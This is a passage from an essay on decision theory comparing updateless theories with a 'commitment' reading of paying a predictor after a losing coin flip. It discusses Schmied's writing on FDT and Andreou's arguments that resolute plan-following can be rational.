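But the practical recommendations are the same only for people who have made the commitment, and made it early enough. Suppose a woman has never thought about the matter, and a predictor asks her for $100 after the coin has landed tails. Under an updateless theory, she should pay, because she would have agreed to the arrangement at the start. On the commitment reading, she has no reason to pay, since she has no commitment to keep. The recommendations also differ if the predictor studied her before she made the commitment, because by CDT's standards a later commitment can't improve a prediction he has already made.

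A commenter on *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory* objects that if we agree we should sometimes force our later selves to be irrational, we give up on finding a better account of rationality before we have ruled one out. Schmied himself doesn't ultimately accept the commitment reading. Another reader compared the conflict to the one between judging individual acts by their consequences and judging general rules by theirs. Schmied replied that defenders of FDT are making a stranger claim, that the apparently irrational act is correct. He thinks they are right but haven't properly explained why. In *Decision theory and metaphysics*, he treats commitment as a starting point and argues that the full view depends on metaphysical claims, which he defends.

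One can also reject the assumption that keeping such a commitment would be irrational. Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, examines arguments that a rational agent can be *resolute*, meaning she can carry out a plan even when she would now prefer to do something else. On some of these arguments, it can be rational not to reconsider a plan. On others, where ways of deliberating are evaluated first instead of single acts, it is rational to act on a way of deliberating that benefits the agent overall, even when it calls for an act she doesn't prefer. If an argument of this kind succeeds, the woman who made the general commitment may be acting rationally when she hands over her $100. The argument would still have to be extended to cover someone who never made a plan.
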